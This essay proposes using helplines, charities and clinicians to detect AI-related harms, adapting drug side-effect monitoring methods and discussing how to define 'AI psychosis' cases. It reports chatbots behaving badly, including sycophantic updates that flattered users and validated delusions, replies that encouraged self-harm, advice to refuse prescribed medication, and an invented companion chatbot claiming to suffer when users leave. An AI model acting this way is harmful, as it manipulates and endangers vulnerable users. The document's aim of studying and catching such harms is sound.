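# Helplines, charities and clinicians as early-warning systems for AI-related harms

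## How calls for help could reveal harm from AI

When an AI system harms someone, or when one person uses an AI system to harm another, the first outsider to hear about it may well be a crisis line volunteer, a charity worker or a doctor. Medicines regulators learn about side effects from doctors' and patients' reports, and health agencies monitor ordinary clinics for the first sign of an outbreak. Calls for help might reveal harm from AI in a similar way. The idea has some support, though it is much less clear how well it would work. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on psychosis in chatbot users, proposes adapting Britain's reporting scheme for drug side effects to cover mental health harms from AI.

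In an invented example, after an update, a companion app's chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or partner, starts telling users that it suffers when they log off. That month, a fifteen-year-old texts a children's helpline because she is too frightened to sleep while the chatbot is "alone". A man in another city rings a crisis line after sitting up with the chatbot for three nights, and he is thinking about suicide. A community nurse visits a patient who has not left his flat for nine days and who explains that he is keeping the chatbot company. The helpline worker files the first conversation under "online safety", the crisis-line volunteer files the second under "suicidal thoughts", and the nurse writes "social withdrawal". Each of them has done the job properly, but nobody connects the three cases, and no regulator hears about the update.

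### What surveillance means

In public health, "surveillance" means the ongoing, organised collection and study of health data, with the results going to people who can use them to prevent harm. Hall, Correa and colleagues reviewed that definition for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in *Lexicon, Definitions, and Conceptual Framework for Public Health Surveillance* and decided to keep it. They treat a set of records as surveillance only when someone has a defined question and will use the answer to guide prevention. So a charity that counts its calls once a year for a fundraising leaflet is not doing surveillance, even if it counts them carefully.

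The definition in NCBI's *Public Health Surveillance* (2013), an entry in the US government's index of medical research, also covers spotting unusual events. This is especially relevant to AI because many of the harms are new, but it is also hard to do. Hall and colleagues point out that surveillance can fail when a serious threat exists but nobody yet knows what to measure. For example, no helpline had a category on its form for chatbots that say they suffer.

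Health agencies can seldom count every case of a condition. In sentinel surveillance, they choose a set of sites, ask them all to report in the same way, and look for change over time. Hall and colleagues recommend it where no national system exists, where large surveys would cost too much, or where a condition is so common that recording every case would be impractical. The first of these plainly applies to AI harms today. The chosen sites do not represent the whole country, although they can show trends in one area or age group in detail. Ten helplines would make a sentinel system if they all asked the same question about chatbots in the same words, rather than each writing about AI in its newsletter.

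Analysts search such data for a signal, meaning information that suggests a new or changed link between an exposure and a harm. A signal has to be strong enough to justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove cause. The three invented records would probably qualify if someone compared them, though all three people might already have been unwell and would have fixated on something else. A signal also doesn't require a large number of cases. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems after release, would escalate cases by severity, so one grave incident could trigger action even when many mild ones had not.

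Exposure means that the person harmed used an AI system or had one used against them. The denominator is the number of people or contacts from which the cases came. A contact is one call, chat, text, email or form. Forty cases among 1,000 contacts is a rate 100 times higher than forty among 100,000. Counting people can give a different rate from counting contacts, because one teenager who texts five times makes five contacts.

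Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a rising number of incidents can mislead, because it combines changes in how readily people report, how widely people use the system, and how often a given amount of use ends in harm. As an example, they estimate that Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in roughly 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful conversations therefore rose by two thirds, while their share of the total fell from about 60% to about a third.

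Those figures are rough because they extrapolate from OpenAI's published numbers to every company's chatbots. The framework's own uncertainty model gives only a 59% chance that exposure grew while harm per conversation fell. Even so, someone who saw only the count of bad conversations would have concluded that chatbots were getting more dangerous to talk to, when on these estimates they were getting safer and far more people were talking to them.

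### Who hears what

A frontline service here means any helpline, charity or clinical service that people contact directly for help. Different services hear quite different things.

Conversations on crisis lines are short and often anonymous, and the worker is trying to keep someone alive, which leaves little room for questions about software. Children's helplines hear from people whom many surveys leave out, on anything from exams to sex, so they are well placed to hear about a new form of online cruelty while it is still confined to a few schools. Services for victims of image abuse may see the picture itself, the site that hosts it and sometimes the name of the app that made it. Fraud lines can record how the scammer first made contact, how much the victim paid and by what method. But they can miss the use of AI, because a person who was tricked by a cloned voice may never learn that it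 was cloned.

Mental health charities often know people for longer, and many also work with families. Harmless, a British charity, runs separate services for people who self-harm, people in suicide crisis, people bereaved by suicide, and carers, relatives and friends. A service for the bereaved could hear about a chat log that relatives found only after a death. The charity's article *The Question Isn't Why People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support* (Thompson, 2026) emphasises loneliness and the shortage of human support that people can reach. This matters for interpreting calls, because a caller who relies heavily on a chatbot may have been in trouble well before they started using it.

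Psychiatric services see far fewer people but know much more about each one, including their diagnosis, medication and what they were like before using the chatbot. Health providers' records are probably the best way to get representative data on chatbot harm, according to Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* (large language models, the technology behind chatbots).

Services do notice changes without being asked to look for them. In October 2026 the Irish youth messaging service spunout reported that chatbots were referring more young people to it, and that these young people arrived in greater distress (Casey, 2026, *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*). A referral does not show that the chatbot did any harm, and the chatbot may well have done some good.

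### Two families of harm

The first kind of harm comes from talking to an AI system. A chatbot may agree with a delusion and build on it, or it may encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. Some users come to depend on a chatbot and withdraw from other people, and some act on bad advice about their health or money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts, found that companion apps have tens of millions of users and that a small share of them show more loneliness and less social contact. It describes the evidence on mental health as mixed.

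In the second group of harms, someone uses AI against the victim. "Nudifying" software turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, which an extortionist may threaten to send to the victim's family unless the victim pays. A fraudster may use AI to imitate a relative's voice on the phone. Bengio and colleagues consider such harms well documented but found little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

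Harm to chatbot users leaves different evidence from harm to people whom others target using AI. A chatbot user usually knows which product they were using, and the company may well have a full log of the conversation. The victim of a fake nude may never have used an AI product, and the toolmaker's customer is the offender, who has no reason to complain. The total number of attempted attacks, which is needed to calculate a rate, is also hard to estimate because attackers do not identify themselves and failed attacks go unreported. For this reason, when Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on deepfake scams, which use faked video or audio of real people, they could not tell whether the risk was rising or falling. Some cases involve both kinds of harm. For example, a stranger might blackmail a boy with a fake picture, and when the boy asks a chatbot what to do, it might tell him to pay.

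### What testing and company monitoring miss

Calls for help could reveal harms that AI companies miss when they test their systems before release, partly because the results of those tests do not reliably predict what happens in use. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". They cite a study in which researchers trained models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored almost the same as more reliable models on standard tests.

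OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update early had liked it, as one might expect in hindsight, since it flattered them. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company also acknowledged that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

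Testing has since broadened. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most evaluations in this area had focused on emergencies, and offers a wider set of conversations that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped to develop. Outside groups also run tests, and one of them, the child safety group Common Sense Media, found that a version of ChatGPT for teenagers failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Tests like these can show what a system is liable to do, but not how many teenagers have encountered that behaviour or what happened to them afterwards.

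Companies also monitor their systems after release, and sometimes this works well. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within three days of starting the rollout and began to withdraw the update the day after. But that was a sudden change across a whole product, which is the easiest kind to see. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a paper on AI in healthcare, argues that monitoring concentrates on acute dangers such as suicide and would miss harms that build up over many conversations, because no single reply looks dangerous. Averages across all users can also hide harm to one group. In an example from *The Watchtower Imperative*, longer sessions might mean healthy interest among adults but growing dependence among adolescents.

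The volume of disturbing messages can also exceed what a company's staff can review. OpenAI is making an effort to improve ChatGPT's replies, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory ones by 65 to 80%. But the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. When people run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own machines, nobody reviews the conversations at all. This probably matters most for the second family of harm, because offenders have good reason to prefer a tool that nobody monitors.

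A company may not act on a warning even when it reaches senior executives. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that one of the first signs of trouble at OpenAI came in March 2025, when executives received a wave of odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. That month, the company's safety researchers and a team at MIT published a study, which included a month-long trial with 981 people, and found the worst mental and social outcomes among the heaviest users. The researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea went no further until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

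Outsiders could not easily have pressed the point because they did not have the data. Feedback and usage records go to the vendors, who treat them as commercial secrets, as Reiter complains. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the information available after release into data on where companies have integrated a model, how people use the resulting applications, and impacts and incidents. Frontline services have nothing to offer on the first two, but they may know about impacts and incidents that the company does not, such as a hospital admission, an emptied bank account or a girl who has stopped going to school.

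Social media posts could also give early warning of harm from AI. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) argues that existing ways of finding these harms are too slow and too narrow, and uses posts to look for new harms. Posts are plentiful and quick to collect, but a helpline worker can ask the caller follow-up questions.

### What the services cannot see

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before her death but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Unlike most people in distress, she was in contact with a clinician, but the clinician had no disclosure to record. Any system that depends on people asking for help will miss those who confide in a chatbot instead.

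Helplines, charities and clinicians will miss some harms from AI. Some callers don't mention a chatbot because it seems irrelevant or because they are ashamed. Someone deep in a delusion that a chatbot supports is unlikely to seek help, because they don't think anything is wrong. These services also don't see most users, who are content, so they can't work out from their own records how risky a product is.

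Two of the sources on AI monitoring are wary of relying on reports from the people affected. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) says that user complaints and similar after-the-fact signs are unlikely to be enough by themselves, and warns that organisations keep their data in silos. Mengesha and colleagues go further, saying that some harms are too private or diffuse for individual incident reports to capture and need surveys and platform data instead. Their example is self-harm involving chatbots, which is a problem that a crisis line seems well placed to hear about.

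Helpline calls are more useful for discovering harms from AI than for measuring them. A person who would never fill in an incident form may still call a helpline. Three such calls would provide almost no evidence of how common a problem is, but they could be enough to show that it exists.

### From a call to a decision

For a call to lead to any change in an AI product or in the rules that govern it, five things have to happen in order:

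1. A person discloses the problem, and mentions the AI system.
2. A worker records it in a form that someone else can find later.
3. Someone pools the records of several services.
4. An analyst detects a change in the pooled records.
5. A body with the power to act, such as a regulator or the company itself, does so.

In the invented case, the second step failed because the problem was recorded as "social withdrawal", so a search of the files for "chatbot" would have missed it. Losses at the early steps also multiply. Suppose the companion app's update badly upset 1,000 people and one in five of them, or 200, told a frontline service. If workers noted the chatbot in a quarter of those cases, 50 would remain. If the services that share their records held two fifths of those 50, the analyst would see 20.

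Twenty may be enough to detect a rise in harm, provided the same share of cases is lost each month. If the number of people harmed doubles, the analyst's count rises from 20 to 40, which shows the increase even though the true total remains unknown. Mengesha and colleagues make the general point that steady biases cancel out in comparisons between two periods. But biases can change. A television report on the app could double the number of callers who think to mention it, even if harm has not increased.

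The fifth step can fail even when the earlier steps succeed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, OpenAI staff found the logs and debated whether to alert the police months before a deadly school shooting. The company's threshold for a report was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The Decoder reports that OpenAI contacted the police after learning of the attack, in which eight people died.

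## How drug regulators find side effects in reports

For about sixty years, medicines regulators have collected scattered complaints like the ones nobody connected in the companion-app example. This work is called pharmacovigilance, and much of its data comes from spontaneous reports, which clinicians, users or companies send in about suspected adverse events without anyone having searched for cases systematically. An adverse event is a harmful event that follows exposure to a product, whether or not the product caused it. Someone who starts a new tablet on Monday and has a heart attack on Tuesday has had an adverse event, even if the heart attack would have happened anyway.

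### From thalidomide to shared databases

Around 1960, thousands of women who had taken the sedative thalidomide in pregnancy gave birth to babies with severe limb defects. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a draft report from an international council of medical science bodies, describes how the disaster showed how poor drug safety data was. The World Health Organization (WHO) responded in 1968 by starting a programme for countries to share individual reports of suspected side effects.

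Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which *An Echo Chamber of One* proposes adapting for AI, dates from the mid-1960s. The chairman of the country's drug safety committee asked doctors and dentists to report any unexpected reaction (*Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*). Patients, carers and companies can now report too (*Pharmacogenetics and adverse drug reports*).

The American equivalent is FAERS, the adverse event database of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It receives nearly two million reports a year from companies and several hundred thousand directly from the public, according to Ball and Dal Pan (2022) in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*. Companies have a legal duty to report. WHO's database, VigiBase, pools reports from 140 countries and held about 36 million in August 2023.

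A report to the FDA needs four things to be valid: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an adverse reaction. A patient's age or sex can be enough to make them identifiable. Most reports also contain a free-text account, which Ball and Dal Pan say often holds valuable details that the standard fields leave out. The nurse's record in the companion-app example has a patient, a reporter and an event ("social withdrawal"), but it would not be valid because it names no product.

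### Two ratios from one table

Nobody can read two million reports a year closely, so regulators use statistics to decide which ones to read. They compare how often reports on one product mention a given event with how often reports on all other products do. In a made-up example, 20 of the 200 reports on product A mention delusions, compared with 100 of the 10,000 reports on all other products.

| | Delusions | No delusions | Total |
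|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other products | c = 100 | d = 9,900 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of A's reports that mention delusions by the share among the other products:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds in place of shares, so it divides delusion reports by non-delusion reports in each row:

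ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (20 ÷ 180) ÷ (100 ÷ 9,900) = 11

When an event is rare in both rows, b is almost the same as a + b and the two ratios are nearly equal. British regulators use the PRR and the Dutch pharmacovigilance centre uses the ROR, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. If A had no connection with delusions, either ratio should be around 1.

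The PRR is a way of choosing what to investigate. A PRR of 10 doesn't mean that A's users are ten times as likely to become deluded, because the table counts reports, not users, and risk can't be calculated from reports alone. If A's users sent in another 1,800 complaints, all about headaches, delusions would fall to 20 of 2,000 reports, or 1%, and the PRR would drop from 10 to 1, even though just as many people were deluded as before. The ratios do carry some information about risk. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) notes that drugs with higher ratios tend to show higher relative risks in later studies.

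### Small counts and alarm thresholds

Suppose product B has only ten reports, one of which mentions delusions. Its ROR against the same 10,000 other reports is also 11. The 95% confidence interval, which indicates how far chance alone might have moved the figure, runs from about 7 to 18 for A and from about 1.4 to 88 for B. Even B's lower limit is above 1, so a regulator who looked only at that limit would open an inquiry because of one report.

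Bayesian shrinkage deals with this by first assuming that a product is ordinary, then adjusting the estimate according to the reports. VigiBase's version, the information component, compares the observed number of reports with the number expected if product and event were unrelated. It adds a half to both numbers and takes the base-2 logarithm of their ratio, so 0 means "as expected". In the invented database, A has 20 delusion reports where about 2.4 would be expected. The raw ratio of 8.5 (lower than the PRR because the expected figure includes A's own reports) shrinks only slightly, to 7.2. B has one report against an expected 0.1, and adding the halves reduces its ratio from 9.9 to 2.5. B's lower limit then falls well below 0 on the logarithmic scale, so B isn't flagged.

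Estimates from small counts in real data can be just as unreliable. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* found an ROR of 18.1 for completed suicide with the weight-loss drug liraglutide in FAERS, based on very few cases. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* (Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues, 2024) found an ROR of 0.18 for the same drug and event in VigiBase. The two estimates differ a hundredfold and point in opposite directions.

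Regulators therefore combine a test on the ratio with a minimum number of reports. A common European rule requires the lower limit of the ROR to be above 1 and at least three or five reports. An older rule requires three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic (a test against chance) of at least 4. *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists* (Gendreau and Potenza, 2014) applied this older rule to reports of gambling, compulsive shopping and similar behaviour in people taking certain Parkinson's drugs. Drug databases therefore cover changes in behaviour as well as physical side effects such as rashes and liver damage.

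The European Medicines Agency says the choice of threshold affects performance much more than the choice of ratio. It advises anyone getting too many false alarms to raise the minimum number of reports rather than the minimum ratio, because a real but modest risk produces only a modest ratio.

Most of these alarms are false. Candore, Monzon and colleagues, in *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance*, tested such rules on the EU's database against 37,154 known reactions. A minimum of three reports produced 46,309 alarms, of which about 10% matched a known reaction. Requiring five reports removed some 15,400 false alarms and lost 434 true ones, which looks like a good trade. For reactions discovered only after a drug went on sale, the ones that matter for early warning, 3% of alarms were true at the three-report minimum.

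The rules also missed most known reactions, usually because the database held no reports of them. Only 19.5% of known reactions, or 7,256, had at least one report, and the three-report rule picked up 63% of these.

Human reviewers then cut the list down. In 2025 the EU database received about 1.77 million reports, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance for the European Parliament* (2026). The agency's staff reviewed in detail 1,201 potential signals from the database and other sources, such as medical journals. The EU's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, some of which came from national agencies, and recommended new product information for 26. A helpline network would have far fewer records, but it would still need someone to review potential signals and reject most of them.

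### How much goes unreported

Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting scheme. A median of 94% of reactions had gone unreported. For more serious reactions, the median fell to 80% in general practice but stayed at 95% in hospitals.

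Underreporting on that scale would ruin a survey, but it cancels out of the ratios if its rate is constant, as it does in comparisons between two periods. If people report one case in twenty, whatever the product or event, all four cells of the table shrink by the same factor. The ROR stays the same if A's users are three times as likely to report any event, because a and b both triple. It also doesn't change if people report delusions more readily than headaches for every product.

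The ROR is distorted when people become more likely to report one particular event for one particular product. If a television programme about product A and delusions triples reports of that pair from 20 to 60, and nothing else changes, the ROR rises from 11 to 33. News stories about side effects can cause this distortion because they link a specific product to a specific harm.

### When publicity raises the count

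Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity or greater awareness rather than by more harm. For example, in 2017 New Zealand's government drug-buying agency moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted about 6 adverse reaction reports a month before any press coverage. The monthly average was 25.5 during the months of newspaper stories and 79 during four months of prime-time television items.

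Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items mentioned, rose sixtyfold, from 0.4 a month to 24. Their share of all reported side effects rose only from about 6% to 10%, because people were reporting much more of everything, including dizziness, which the items had not mentioned. The starting share is based on just two reports, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that publicity distorts ratios considerably less than raw counts.

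MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge mainly to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect develop it or blame the medicine for a symptom they would have had anyway. If they're right, some patients did feel worse, even though the tablet's chemistry was not the cause. A count of reports cannot distinguish these patients from people who were already unwell and only then thought to report it.

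An earlier and larger scare involved Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet. In 2007 its makers moved production from Canada to Germany, which changed the tablet's inactive ingredients and appearance. New Zealand had received 14 reports of side effects in 30 years, and then more than 1,400 in 18 months, although the active ingredient was the same, according to *The Nocebo Effect*.

Official warnings can have a similar effect. French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after the problem was highlighted in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. Announcing an investigation can therefore increase the number of reports that the regulator goes on to analyse.

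### A true alarm and a false one

RotaShield, a vaccine against a common stomach virus, went on sale in the United States in August 1998. By early July 1999, the national vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the gut folds into another. CDC found that 14 of the reports were unsolicited and that eight of the babies had needed surgery. An estimated 1.5 million doses had been given by then, so there was about one report per 100,000 doses. Some babies develop the condition without any vaccine, but CDC (1999) still recommended postponing further use while it gathered more data.

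The trials before licensing had given only a hint of the problem. Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 on placebo had developed the condition, a difference that could easily have been chance, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. After the reports came in, health agencies ran a case-control study, which compares affected babies with similar healthy ones, and separately analysed the cases themselves. These confirmed the link, and by October 1999 the manufacturer had recalled the vaccine, according to CDC. So fifteen reports were enough to stop a product within a year of its launch, mainly because the event was distinctive and health agencies could quickly run a proper study.

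In July 2023, European regulators opened a review of semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Wegovy, in response to reports of suicidal thoughts. Schoretsanitis and colleagues then searched VigiBase and found 94 reports of suicidal ideation among 30,527 reports on semaglutide. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) was 1.45, with a lower limit of 1.18. This passed the usual threshold, and they called for urgent clarification.

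The same data gave reasons for doubt. When the researchers removed reports that also mentioned antidepressants, the ROR fell to 1.28 and the information component no longer passed its threshold, which suggests that some of these patients were already depressed. The ROR also depended heavily on the comparison. It was 1.45 against all other drugs, but 3.86 against metformin and 5.56 against dapagliflozin, which are both diabetes drugs. The data ran to the end of August 2023, eight weeks after the European review began, so publicity may have prompted some reports.

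The FDA settled the matter in January 2026, after two and a half years. FDA (2026) pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials of semaglutide and related drugs, with 107,910 patients, and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It also compared insurance records for 2.2 million people with diabetes who had started one of these drugs or an alternative, and found no increase in intentional self-harm. Placebo-controlled trials of this kind usually exclude suicidal patients, so they may provide little evidence about the most vulnerable, but two large and quite different studies agreed. The FDA asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from the labels of the weight-loss versions.

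### What carries over to AI

A chatbot has no dose, but that probably doesn't prevent regulators' methods from being applied to it. The ratios don't use dose, and drug reports often lack it. Information on how often the patient took the drug was missing from 61% of the semaglutide cases and 76% of the liraglutide cases that Schoretsanitis and colleagues examined. Dose matters later, when an investigator judges whether the product caused the harm in a single case. Hours of use per day, or the length of the longest session, could partly substitute for dose there, though people who are already unwell may also talk to a chatbot for longer.

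Changes to the product are a bigger problem. Most routine screening looks for links between a medicine and a harm that stay constant over time, as the European Medicines Agency acknowledges. But a company can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight, and OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update of April 2025 within days. Suppose a chatbot has 2,000 old reports, of which 20, or 1%, mention delusions, the same share as for other products. A bad update then brings 20 new reports, of which six mention delusions. The new reports alone give a PRR of 30, but combining them with the old ones gives 26 mentions in 2,020 reports, a PRR of 1.3, which is too low to trigger an alert.

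Splitting the reports by version, however, can leave too few for each version to reveal a problem. If product A's 200 reports were spread evenly over ten versions, each version would have 20 reports and two mentions of delusions. None would reach the minimum of three, although each would still have a ratio of 10. According to the European agency's guidance, analysing subgroups separately works better than analysing all reports together when the database is large, but perhaps not when it is small. Any database of AI harms will be small at first, so splitting it by version may not help.

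Drug regulators can monitor products that change by watching for sudden rises in the number of reports on each one, whatever the reports are about. This method was designed to catch problems such as faulty manufacturing or growing abuse of a drug. The agency warns that little research has tested how well it works, and that wider use or a burst of publicity can also increase reports. For AI, the method would work much better if companies published a dated log of their changes, so that analysts could compare the weeks before and after each change.

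Few callers could name the version they had been using, but many could give a date and the name of the app. Someone else could use those two facts and a log to work out the version, though perhaps only roughly, because companies often give different users different versions on the same day.

Without a log, clinicians may not recognise the cause of a harm they see. In 2011 a new formulation of Eltroxin reached Israel, and health professionals began hearing from patients with signs of too much or too little thyroid hormone. According to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, they did not connect these symptoms to the new formulation because they did not know the tablet had changed. The manufacturer had made similar changes in Denmark and New Zealand years before, each followed by hundreds of reports, but the information had not properly reached the Israeli health ministry.

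The Israeli account describes the episode there as a failure of safety monitoring, while the New Zealand researchers describe theirs as a health scare. Both may be right about their own country. In either case, doctors needed to know about the change before they could begin to find out which it was.

Two people taking the same tablet also take the same drug, but two users of one chatbot may have completely different conversations. A ratio calculated for the whole product combines homework help with all-night conversations about secret missions. It might make more sense to compare types of use, such as companion role-play against everything else, though the worker would have to ask one more question. However, a chatbot user may have the full transcript, while doctors investigating a drug reaction rarely have such a detailed record of the exposure.

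The method also assumes that the other products in the database are varied and that most of them don't cause the event. If every popular chatbot feeds delusions to about the same extent, comparing one with the rest gives a ratio of about 1, and the analyst misses the harm. Adding contacts about video games, social media and gambling sites would help, although semaglutide's range from 1.45 to 5.56 shows how much the result can depend on which products are compared.

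Frontline services have a further limitation because the people who contact them are already in trouble. If half of all other contacts to a crisis line mention suicidal thoughts, the PRR for a chatbot cannot exceed 2, even if every chatbot user who calls mentions them. The ROR has no such ceiling, but a high background rate still makes a difference harder to detect. The ratios will work best for complaints that are normally rare, such as a chatbot that says it suffers when its user logs off, and worst for problems that crisis lines hear about every day.

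When people use AI to harm others, there is usually no suspect product to put in the top row of the table, because victims such as a woman who finds a fake nude of herself online cannot say which program was used. A charity could still compare kinds of offence, for instance whether blackmailers demand money more often when the picture is fake than when it is real. That would reveal a change in tactics, which might help the police, but it would not identify a product to fix.

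The largest gap between drug and chatbot monitoring is in checking a warning after it has been raised. Regulators could check reports about RotaShield against the number of doses given, and reports about semaglutide against pooled trials and insurance records. For chatbots, the closest equivalent to a prescription count is the company's own record of who used what and for how long, and no outsider can routinely link that to hospital records. Chatbot trials exist but are small. The one by OpenAI and MIT had 981 participants, so it would have turned up about one case of a harm that affects one user in 1,000.

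## Deciding what counts as an AI-related case

Calculating a ratio for a chatbot requires a case definition, a written rule for which contacts or patients count as cases related to it. The choice of rule matters a great deal when the harm arises in conversation. *A Risk Ontology for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that estimates of how often psychotherapy has unwanted effects range from 3% to over 50%, depending on the definition and method.

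Counts of AI cases vary just as much, depending on the definition used. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched psychiatric notes at a Tennessee hospital and found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes contained a relevant mention of AI. For 17 of them the use was neutral, such as looking up recipes. Another 28 had woven AI into a delusion, but their notes recorded no chatbot use. The remaining 28 had used a chatbot in a way that made their psychosis worse, and the raters thought it had set off symptoms in someone previously healthy in only three of these cases.

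### The parts AI can play

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, and two co-authors sort chatbot-related psychosis by the chatbot's role. He describes four roles in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’* (2026). The chatbot can be a catalyst that sets off symptoms in a healthy person, an amplifier that worsens existing symptoms, a co-author that develops a dangerous story with the user, or the object of the delusion. Bergson and colleagues used the same four. A helpline hears about much more than psychosis, so it needs a wider list and a simpler rule. One workable rule is to count a contact as AI-related if an AI system plays some part in the problem described, but not if a chatbot only referred the caller or wrote the message.

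A chatbot may worsen an illness that it did not cause. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when he came to a psychosis clinic. After six weeks of medication he had improved little and was now spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His chatbot use can't explain why he fell ill, but it might help explain his slow recovery. His case should count as AI-related, provided the record shows that the illness came first.

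It is harder to tell whether an abuser used AI. Suppose a girl texts a helpline that boys at school are passing round a nude picture of her that she never posed for. They may have used an AI app or ordinary photo editing, and she can't tell which. Child Helpline International, a network with more than 150 member helplines, warns in its 2026 guidelines that children and even some staff may not recognise AI-made images as "real" abuse. A helpline that counted only cases where the victim mentioned AI would therefore miss many. It would do better to count her case and mark AI use as suspected.

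Bad advice from a chatbot can do harm even when something else caused the illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. ChatGPT told him he was having a spiritual awakening and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that the emergency department had prescribed. He cited a chatbot's advice when he refused it. Shah and Morrin consider the substances he had taken the more likely cause of his mania, but the case still counts as AI-related because he refused treatment, citing that advice.

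*His psychosis was a mystery* (Dolan, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man in Seattle who became convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He actually had bromide poisoning from a health experiment he began after consulting ChatGPT. The outcome was psychosis, but the chatbot's role was giving bad advice, so a case record needs separate fields for role and outcome.

Sometimes AI is only the theme of a delusion. A helpline should tally such calls separately if the caller has never used a chatbot but believes, for example, that ChatGPT controls his heating. In a harder example from Torous, someone who is developing schizophrenia uses a chatbot and decides that it has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness, but no counsellor could establish that in one call, so the practical test is whether the person used the system. This person did, so the case counts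 as AI-related, with "theme" recorded as AI's role.

Even that test fails for social media feeds, which nearly everyone uses. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who felt that platforms were reading their thoughts or choosing content to harass them. The algorithms behind these feeds are arguably AI and do select what each user sees, so a case definition has to state whether they count as AI.

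A student who texts a helpline because a chatbot gave her the number doesn't count as an AI-related case. If she did, the rise in referrals that spunout reported would look like a rise in harm. But if the chatbot gave her the number only after an hour of helping her write a goodbye letter, she counts because of that help. Similarly, a tenant who emails a housing charity in smooth legal English written by a chatbot doesn't count. But if he missed a court hearing because the chatbot had invented a deadline, his case belongs under bad advice.

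### The argument over "AI psychosis"

"AI psychosis", the best-known label for any of these harms, isn't a formal diagnosis, and psychiatrists disagree about whether it should become one.

*An Echo Chamber of One* gives arguments for and against recognising a distinct condition. In favour, recognition would prompt clinicians to ask about chatbots, much as the listing of gaming disorder raised awareness of problem gaming. Researchers would have shared criteria, regulators would have something to log, and companies would find the problem harder to ignore. The reported cases also look unusual, because the patients have delusions, often grandiose, but rarely hallucinations or disordered speech. Unlike the televisions that have long featured in people's delusions, a chatbot can discuss the delusion with the person and add to it.

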